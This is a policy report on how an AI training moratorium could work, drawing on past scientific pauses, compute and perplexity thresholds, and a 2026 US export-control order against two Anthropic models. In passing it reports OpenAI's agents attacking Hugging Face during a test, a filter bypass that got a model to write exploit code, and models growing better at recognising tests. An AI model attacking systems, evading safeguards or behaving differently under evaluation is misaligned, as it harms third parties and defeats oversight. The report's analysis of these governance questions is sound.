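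Gain-of-function research, as the term is used here, makes a virus more dangerous in order to study how it might evolve. In October 2014, the Obama administration stopped new and continued funding for some of this research. The pause followed biosafety incidents at federal facilities, according to Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on 'gain-of-function' studies*. It covered projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily through the air.

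The U.S. government could check compliance largely through its own grant process, since it already decided which projects to pay for. Privately funded and foreign laboratories were outside the pause unless they wanted American public money. The pause was also only partial. Francis Collins, who ran the NIH, said the agency had continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function experiments throughout, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

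The pause ended after just over three years, when the health department had a new review framework ready. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) describes the framework, under which a panel from several disciplines would review the riskiest proposals before the government funded them. Scientists who thought the research did more harm than good objected to restarting it. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy.

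### Gene-edited babies and a moratorium that never took hold

The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier to change the DNA of a human embryo, and the resulting child can pass such changes on to its own children. Some scientists called for a moratorium in 2015. That December, the organisers of an international summit declared it "irresponsible" to create genetically modified children before anyone knew it was safe, but they had no means of enforcing this.

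In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two babies whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other researchers had known about his plans and had not stopped him, which Vermeer counts as a failure of governance. His work violated the rules of Chinese ministries, but those rules had not prevented the births. After his announcement, a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then amended its criminal law to make implanting a gene-edited embryo a crime in its own right from March 2021.

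In March 2019, several leading figures in gene editing called for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing. They wanted countries to commit voluntarily to withholding approval for a time and to set up an international framework, as Progress Educational Trust's *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* reports. MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) noted that some of them had also signed the 2015 statement. Other prominent scientists thought a moratorium unnecessary. The US National Academies and the World Health Organization later published reports that proposed safeguards and conditions for future clinical use but did not recommend a moratorium.

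### What seems to have made the difference

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear tests | Gain-of-function research | Heritable editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who had to stop** | Laboratories in a young field | Three governments | Laboratories with US federal funding | Any capable team in the world |
| **How visible a breach was** | Poorly, except through publication or rumour | Clearly in the atmosphere, less so underground | Visible to the funder in grant applications | Poorly, until someone announced a birth |
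| **What was at stake** | Little money at first, then a new industry | Military advantage | Mainly research grants | Scientific prestige, with no established market |
| **Who controlled the funding** | The NIH, for most US projects | The governments doing the testing | The US government | No single funder |
| **Who took over** | An NIH committee formed during the pause | Nobody, as treaty talks had stalled | A federal review panel | National regulators without common rules |
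| **Outcome** | Seven months, then regulated research | Nearly three years, then collapse | Just over three years, then case-by-case review | No agreed start, and a breach in 2018 |

The two pauses that ended in an orderly way each had both a funder that could refuse to pay and an authority ready to take over, so we can't tell from these cases which mattered more. Having few participants was not enough, because the nuclear moratorium had only three and still collapsed.

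The testing moratorium also ended even though tests were easy to detect. Khrushchev resumed testing openly, knowing that the Americans would detect it. In terms of the two-developer game described earlier, detection was almost certain, but the only penalty was that the other side would start testing again. The 1963 treaty is better evidence that visibility helps, because the same governments banned the tests they could easily detect but failed to agree on a ban on underground tests, which were harder to detect. The comparison is still imperfect, because underground testing let them keep developing weapons, which may have made the ban easier to accept.

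The US government had authority over the scientists it funded and could decide when to lift the gain-of-function pause, but in the weapons-test moratorium neither superpower had authority over the other. A moratorium between states can therefore fail to bind its members, just as a voluntary pause between companies can.

Four cases, chosen because they are well known, cannot establish a general rule, and they differ in so many ways that several explanations fit equally well. Success is also hard to measure. The geneticists' pause has a good reputation partly because the research turned out to be much safer than people had feared, so nobody knows whether the pause prevented any harm. Distillations recounts that James Watson, one of its signatories, later called it "a silly emotional response".

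### Where the comparison with AI training breaks down

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, genetic engineering, the internet and encryption, and found no perfect match. He thinks a nuclear-style system might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical resources that governments can control. Genetic engineering would be a better model for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. Frontier training currently looks more like the nuclear case because of its cost. But a trained model is a file that someone can copy, whereas inspectors can count warheads and track the material inside them.

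Software has been difficult to contain in the past. For about two decades, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, which keeps digital messages secret. Vermeer concludes that the restrictions probably limited its spread, but the users who most worried security officials could still get it, and American companies lost business to foreign competitors. The comparison with nuclear weapons therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors can use chips and data centres to check what developers are training.

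The geneticists' pause is a poor guide to whether a moratorium could withstand the commercial pressure on AI companies. Yi argues that even in the 1970s, the moratorium failed to deal with researchers' emerging commercial motives. Genentech did not exist when the scientists stopped, whereas frontier AI developers already have customers and investors. The NIH could threaten to withhold a laboratory's grant, but no research agency pays for most of the training at OpenAI or Anthropic. The gain-of-function pause also worked through public funding, so it has the same limitation.

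Safety evidence may also go out of date faster in AI than it did in genetics. Geneticists could test weakened bacteria and loosen the rules as they gained experience with much the same organisms. AI developers are trying to build models that can do things earlier ones couldn't, so reassuring tests on one model may be of little use in judging the next. A pause long enough to study today's models could still leave open how to treat later ones.

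Some scholars object to Asilomar as a model. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told participants to leave aside the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers did not invite the biologist Ethan Signer, who wanted to discuss who would benefit from the technology and who would bear the risks. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the Future of Life Institute repeated these faults when it held an invitation-only conference on AI principles and later called for a pause while experts developed rules. An essay published by the Center for Genetics and Society for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary argues that scientific self-regulation can win researchers autonomy in the short run but eventually breeds distrust. These objections are a good reason not to leave the terms of an AI moratorium entirely to the companies, though they don't show that the pause on recombinant DNA research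 was a mistake.

Nuclear history is also an imperfect guide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that compares the present with the years just before and after the first atomic bomb. Several researchers draw a warning from the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. One lesson is that rivals are unlikely to accept an agreement that locks in another country's lead. The review also includes a more hopeful argument, that a disruptive technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, even though most of them fail.

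Vermeer noted in 2024 that warnings about AI catastrophe lacked the detail of nuclear war scenarios, and he doubted that the public would ever fear AI in the same way. The attack on Hugging Face has since given officials a real incident to cite, but it was nowhere near as destructive as Hiroshima. In 1958 Eisenhower and Khrushchev could stop nuclear tests by giving orders to their own weapons programmes, while a president who wanted to stop AI training today would need legal authority over private companies.

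## What a moratorium would forbid and where the line is drawn

Even a government with clear authority over AI companies would have to tell them exactly what to stop. Building and using a frontier model involves several activities, and banning one may barely slow the others.

### The activities a rule could stop

The mildest rule would ban public release. It would keep a dangerous model away from criminals and careless customers, and it would cost the developer revenue. But training and in-house use could continue, as with approval before release. A release ban would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

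A ban on internal deployment would prevent a lab's staff from using its newest model to build the next one. It would also reduce the number of AI agents running inside the company with access to valuable systems. The ban would need an exception for safety testers, who have to run a model to study it, and it would not stop thieves from stealing the model's parameters. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses two milder rules. Lorica considers it practical to make labs test a model before using it to develop the next one, but asks who would set the criteria. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a lab can use a model for research. Public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a lab's training systems, and it would expose the public to the model first.

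A moratorium would usually target large new training runs, which produce the base models that later work depends on. Stopping these runs would prevent jumps in capability from bigger or better base models, but developers could still improve the models they already have. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) saw little difference in OpenAI's published figures between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He attributed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and the shift to models that reason step by step. A halt to better base models in 2023 might therefore have prevented little of that progress.

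A rule could also cover further training of existing models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would do this during a temporary pause. According to The Standard, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems the act covers, or deploy unreleased ones. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on selected examples. It typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so it is much easier to hide. A ban on all modification would also stop developers from correcting dangerous behaviour unless the law exempted safety work. If it did, officials would have to judge which changes were really for safety.

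Another possible rule would forbid developers from using AI systems to build their successors. This would interrupt recursive self-improvement but let human researchers keep working at their own speed and training larger models, so it would limit the pace of development without halting it.

A ban on capabilities research would slow the discovery of methods that get more out of the same chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting such research for this reason, alongside limits on training. But a ban cannot remove methods that researchers have already published, and inspectors cannot count ideas as they count chips. Safety and capabilities research also overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer in some ways and easier to sell.

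A government that wanted to stop frontier capabilities from advancing would probably have to ban new runs, further training and research. If it only wanted time to test each model before customers got it, a release rule might be enough.

### Counting the computation

A ban on large training runs needs a definition of "large". Most laws use a compute threshold measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. For a standard language model, a good approximation of the total is

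C = 6ND

where C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. The model needs about two operations per parameter to predict each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those N counts only the active ones.

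Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The run uses 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^25. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would use 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. The extra data probably wouldn't make the model much more dangerous, but it could make the run illegal.

The formula is useful because a developer can do this calculation before the run starts, and a regulator can later check the result against the number of chips and how long they ran.

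The laws and bills below use similar thresholds for very different purposes. Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation, gives the threshold for S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill.

| Law or bill | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A duty to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A duty to publish safety information and report serious incidents |
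| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Similar duties |
| S. 2938 (bill) | 10^26 operations, which Congress can change by approving a new rule | A review by the Department of Energy before deployment |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, House version (bill) | 10^25 operations, adjusted every year | A temporary ban on training and modification, then approval before deployment |

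A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would face extra duties in Europe, no extra duties under the two state laws, and a complete halt under the House bill. No law passed so far forbids training above its threshold. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they prefer a low limit. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both models were near the frontier in 2025, and both estimates are below 10^25 FLOP.

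### How better methods erode a fixed threshold

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a given capability. It improves as researchers find better training methods and data. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g every year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^25 / g^t FLOP after t years.

If training efficiency triples each year, a model that first required 10^25 FLOP would require 10^25 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, two years later. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it would require 10^25 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer could then legally train an equally capable model with far less compute than the original threshold.

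Estimates of the real rate range from 3 to 60 times a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The practical difference across that range is enormous:

| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | About 6.3 years |
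| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | About 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | About 1.7 years |

The last column assumes that gains continue at the same rate, which is uncertain. A moratorium might slow them, because researchers could no longer test new methods on large runs. But at the top of the range, even a threshold that officials revise every year would be badly out of date before each revision.

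Lowering the threshold helps only while inspectors can still find the runs. *The Closing Window* explains that falling computing requirements eventually let developers train dangerous models on small clusters of chips that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, controlling computation would probably become infeasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who thinks thresholds written into law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

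Her criticism is strongest against a permanent threshold. A threshold could still work for a moratorium of a year or two, especially if officials could lower it quickly. They would have to resist pressure to raise it, because a law meant to cover only the few largest developers needs a higher threshold as training runs grow. But a law meant to prevent a certain level of danger needs a lower one as methods improve. The annual adjustment in the House bill could raise or lower the threshold.

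### Computation after pretraining

The formula works best for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model may produce many attempts at a task and learn from only some of them, so regulators must decide whether to count the compute used for discarded attempts. California's law adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total for the original run. This prevents developers from leaving later training out of the total, but officials then need records of everything a developer has done to the model since pretraining.

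Running a finished model, called inference, also takes computation. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 for the model with 100 billion parameters. That model would have to process 45 trillion tokens before inference had used as much computation as training. Long before then, a user could let the model reason a hundred times longer about a hard problem, or have it try the problem a hundred times and keep the best answer. Either can improve the result without adding to the training total.

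*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model that stays below a training threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that somebody has already trained
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- using unusually large amounts of computation when the model runs.

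Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with little compute.

One proposed remedy is to count both training and inference computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding their logarithms, with a weight on each, as a rough measure of capability. This would account for a developer's ability to trade one for the other. It would be awkward as a legal limit, though, because users decide how long a model runs after training. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, no single company could track how much inference computation it uses.

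### Testing what a model can do

A rule could instead be based on dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already sets rules of this kind for the company's own models. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A government could make such levels binding and forbid further training above them.

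A rule based on tests of ability would cover a dangerous model trained with little computation and exempt a harmless one trained with a lot. But a developer can test a model only after training it, so the dangerous model may exist before anyone knows that the rule applies. Testing at intervals during the run would help, though an ability might appear only after further training or once the model has access to the right tools.

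The tests are also unreliable. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, called the science of capability evaluation underdeveloped, partly because researchers do not understand how changes after pretraining affect performance. Failing a test is good evidence that a model is dangerous, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is safe, particularly as models get better at recognising tests.

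### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that falls between counting computation and testing abilities. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included the proposal in a broader call for limits on superintelligence.

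A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To calculate perplexity, a tester takes text that the model did not see in training and notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The tester then averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × Σ ln p

Here T is the number of tokens, p is the probability the model gave to each correct one, and Σ means summing over all the tokens. Perplexity is e raised to this average. If a model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the log-perplexity would be about 1.39 and the perplexity 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

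Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, which, assuming natural logarithms, means it gave the correct token a typical probability of 37 per cent. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40 per cent) and a later model about 0.76 (47 per cent). The later model began answering mathematical questions that had been open for years.

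These small differences came with large changes in ability. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more new capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also warned that AI could help produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI has not suggested a figure for the limit, but suppose it were 0.70. A developer could continue a run that had fallen to 0.72, but would have to stop at 0.70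 until the new monitor worked. Developers would then move on to the next limit.

Altman and Brockman's statement added a more general principle, that OpenAI wants "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might still be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The first threshold would depend on whether people can monitor the models. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human capabilities improve.

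Perplexity has an advantage over a FLOP count because better training methods lower the score even when computation stays the same. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal comment quoted by thezvi. The measure would work equally well whether people or AI models discovered the better methods. Developers can also track the score during a training run.

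### Why the scores are hard to compare

The first practical problem is that log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens. Two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 1,000. If one model's tokeniser divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. If the other's divides it into 1,250, its log-perplexity is 0.8. A developer could therefore get under a limit, or stay above it, by changing its tokeniser.

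Testers can fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would still have to deal with differences in training data. A developer that trains heavily on code will do better on a test made of code, and one whose training data includes the test will do better still. OpenAI's figures use its private code, which it may not want to give to rivals. A neutral body could keep a secret test set and score every model on it, but developers would first have to agree on what the set should contain.

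Even the comparison among OpenAI's own models is uncertain. thezvi mentioned a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of OpenAI's graph was partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had admitted to using little test data.

Pachocki acknowledges that labs' perplexity scores are hard to compare and lists three other weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also misses improvements outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its score. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Near that minimum, a small drop in the score could mean a large increase in intelligence, so evenly spaced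 limits would allow larger and larger increases.

The most serious weakness of perplexity as a basis for a moratorium is that it misses some improvements, as OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggests. A perplexity limit would need a second rule for later training, and that rule would depend on the immature ability tests described above. thezvi thinks the measure is still useful for tracking a single company's progress, which seems right, but it is a much weaker basis for punishing one company and clearing another.

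The proposal also lacks most of what would make it enforceable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki set no date either, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. It is also unclear how anyone would demonstrate enough "monitorability" to pass the first threshold. So far the proposal outlines a joint voluntary pause, and a government would have to set the limit, appoint an inspector and decide the penalty. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in where the limit is set. If its best models had not yet reached the limit, it could carry on for a while, but if they had already passed it, OpenAI would have to stop at once and its rivals would have time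 to catch up.

### Defining recursive self-improvement

Some lawmakers want to ban a type of AI outright, whatever its score, but their definitions are even harder to apply than a numerical limit. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already qualify. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead requires a system to exceed humans "across most domains". Both texts also cover AI that could disempower humanity, which nobody can safely test for by letting a model try.

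Casar said that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes this as AI building more advanced versions of itself "without human input". If that definition is read literally, a company could easily avoid it by letting AI agents design, run and assess every experiment and having one employee approve the final plan. The press release refers to AI that can develop new AI "instead of humans", which also leaves it unclear whether a project where people and AI share the work would count.

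A broader definition would cover too much. Lorica asks whether it would count if a programmer used an AI coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or if the agent ran the experiments and selected the best results. He distinguishes a limited improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. The distinction makes sense in theory, but faster training software can be both kinds of improvement. A law that covered every such tool would forbid ordinary programming assistance at AI companies, while one that covered only complete automation might apply only after the dangerous feedback loop had begun.

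Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids part of this problem by restricting what staff use a new model for, but it relies on the company's own definitions. A law could instead restrict actions that leave a record. For example, it could forbid AI agents from starting a training run above a certain size, or changing the code for one, unless a named employee had reviewed the decision. Inspectors could check the logs, and the employee would be responsible for what they approved. But an employee who receives a thousand proposed changes a day will probably approve most of them without understanding them.

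## What the US executive can already do to halt a model

Even a well-defined ban on training needs an official with the legal power to enforce it. Soon after the 2023 pause letter, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that no US federal or state body clearly had this power. The FTC, for example, is supposed to protect competition, but a moratorium would have it order rivals to stop and restart training together. Congress has broad power to regulate commerce, but Brookings expected an immediate court challenge even if Congress ordered the moratorium. One likely ground was the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information as well as to speak. Brookings saw a good but untested argument that the amendment lets a company train a model on any data it has obtained lawfully.

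In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two newest models offline with a single letter. It used export law, which Brookings had not considered. Both models had already been trained and were on the market.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strict filters against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

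Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government then learned of their report.

At 5.21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. The requirement covered a customer in Paris, a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Texas, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. The law firm Spencer Fane reports in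 *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. It announced this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

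Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of trusted US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and to their foreign employees (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5, the version that ordinary customers used, remained under the order.

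On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In a letter quoted in the Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters story, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models and to tell the government about any malicious activity. Anthropic had also agreed to work with officials on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models. The promise about future models probably matters most, because it gave officials a part in releases that the original order had not covered. In a post quoted by CNA, Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which is the language of a licensing authority, although the United States had no licensing law for AI models.

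Anthropic published more detailed commitments of its own. It promised to give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, lend them technical staff, and set aside computing power for their tests and research. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

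### How a letter can turn access into an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls an item by publishing a rule that adds it to a list. BIS can instead send one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on certain exports.

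BIS had often used such letters to stop makers of chips and chipmaking equipment from selling to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the instrument familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

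Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Officials review these applications with a "presumption of denial", so the requirement is close to a ban. The second, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

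The first provision was a poor fit for the order, because it concerns a short list of countries and the order covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the law firm found no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

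The order could apply inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. For example, a company that shows the confidential design of a controlled chip to an Indian engineer in Seattle has legally exported the design to India, unless the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States.

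It is hard to say whether a company "releases" a model by letting somebody use it. Handing over the weights probably counts, because anyone with them and enough computing power can run a copy. But a customer who types a question and receives an answer never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release.

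Earlier BIS decisions also count against the order. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown points out that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power.

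One possible defence of the order is that foreign developers can train their own models on another model's answers, a process called distillation, so access would give away part of the model itself. Anthropic has often accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this defence by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If object code doesn't count as a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why a chatbot's answers should count as one because of distillation.

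Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested a better argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might qualify, and the user plainly receives the answer. But most of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with hacking, so this theory justifies a total ban on foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Lutnick's letter also named the models and did not mention particular outputs. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible but uncertain, which seems generous because BIS had often taken the opposite view of cloud services.

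### What review a company can seek

A company that receives an "is informed" letter can apply for the licence, though in this case officials would start from a presumption of denial. It can also ask for reconsideration. With some exceptions, BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* lets a person directly harmed by the bureau's action appeal to its under secretary within 45 days. In June 2026 the under secretary was Jeffrey Kessler. To grant an appeal, he would have had to overrule a letter his superior had signed, and he defended the order before Congress the following month.

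Companies have less protection in court against export controls than against most federal rules. The Administrative Procedure Act normally makes federal agencies consult the public before they issue a rule, and it lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions. But *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, exempts export controls from most of that act. A company would therefore struggle to win by arguing that officials had weighed the evidence badly, though it could still argue that they exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution.

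Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, is an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under both the 2018 act and the law on emergency economic powers, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which made a ruling on the legal question less likely, because courts generally avoid ruling on orders that no longer apply.

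Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. Even a company with a strong legal case might do the same, since its best product would stay unavailable while the case was in court. The government can therefore get concessions by issuing an order that a court might overturn.

### The dispute over evidence and fairness

The two sides described the danger very differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get a working "cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a bypass. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude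 Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could check it.

Kessler told a House committee that the government had assessed the risk itself. When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he referred to a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments examine applications for export licences, but they need not approve an "is informed" letter. The government could therefore act quickly, without anyone outside Commerce having to test its reasoning first.

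Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because probably no developer can make a model that resists every bypass. The company meant this as a criticism, but it also describes a way to get a moratorium on releases. Lutnick could send the same letter to each developer, at least until a court stopped him.

The company agreed that the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Amodei had proposed a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

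Favouritism was a reasonable worry. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and its head, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Cato Institute objected that the rule of law requires officials to treat like cases alike. None of this proves that Lutnick acted out of hostility, but outsiders cannot tell, because the order came in a private letter with no published standard.

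Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him for that standard on 18 June. They also asked about the evidence, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Another question was whether the department had followed the 2018 act's procedure for identifying emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice. One of the four, Ted Lieu, later co-sponsored a bill for a government "kill switch", one of several proposals to put blocking powers into statute.

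### Voluntary review with a threat behind it

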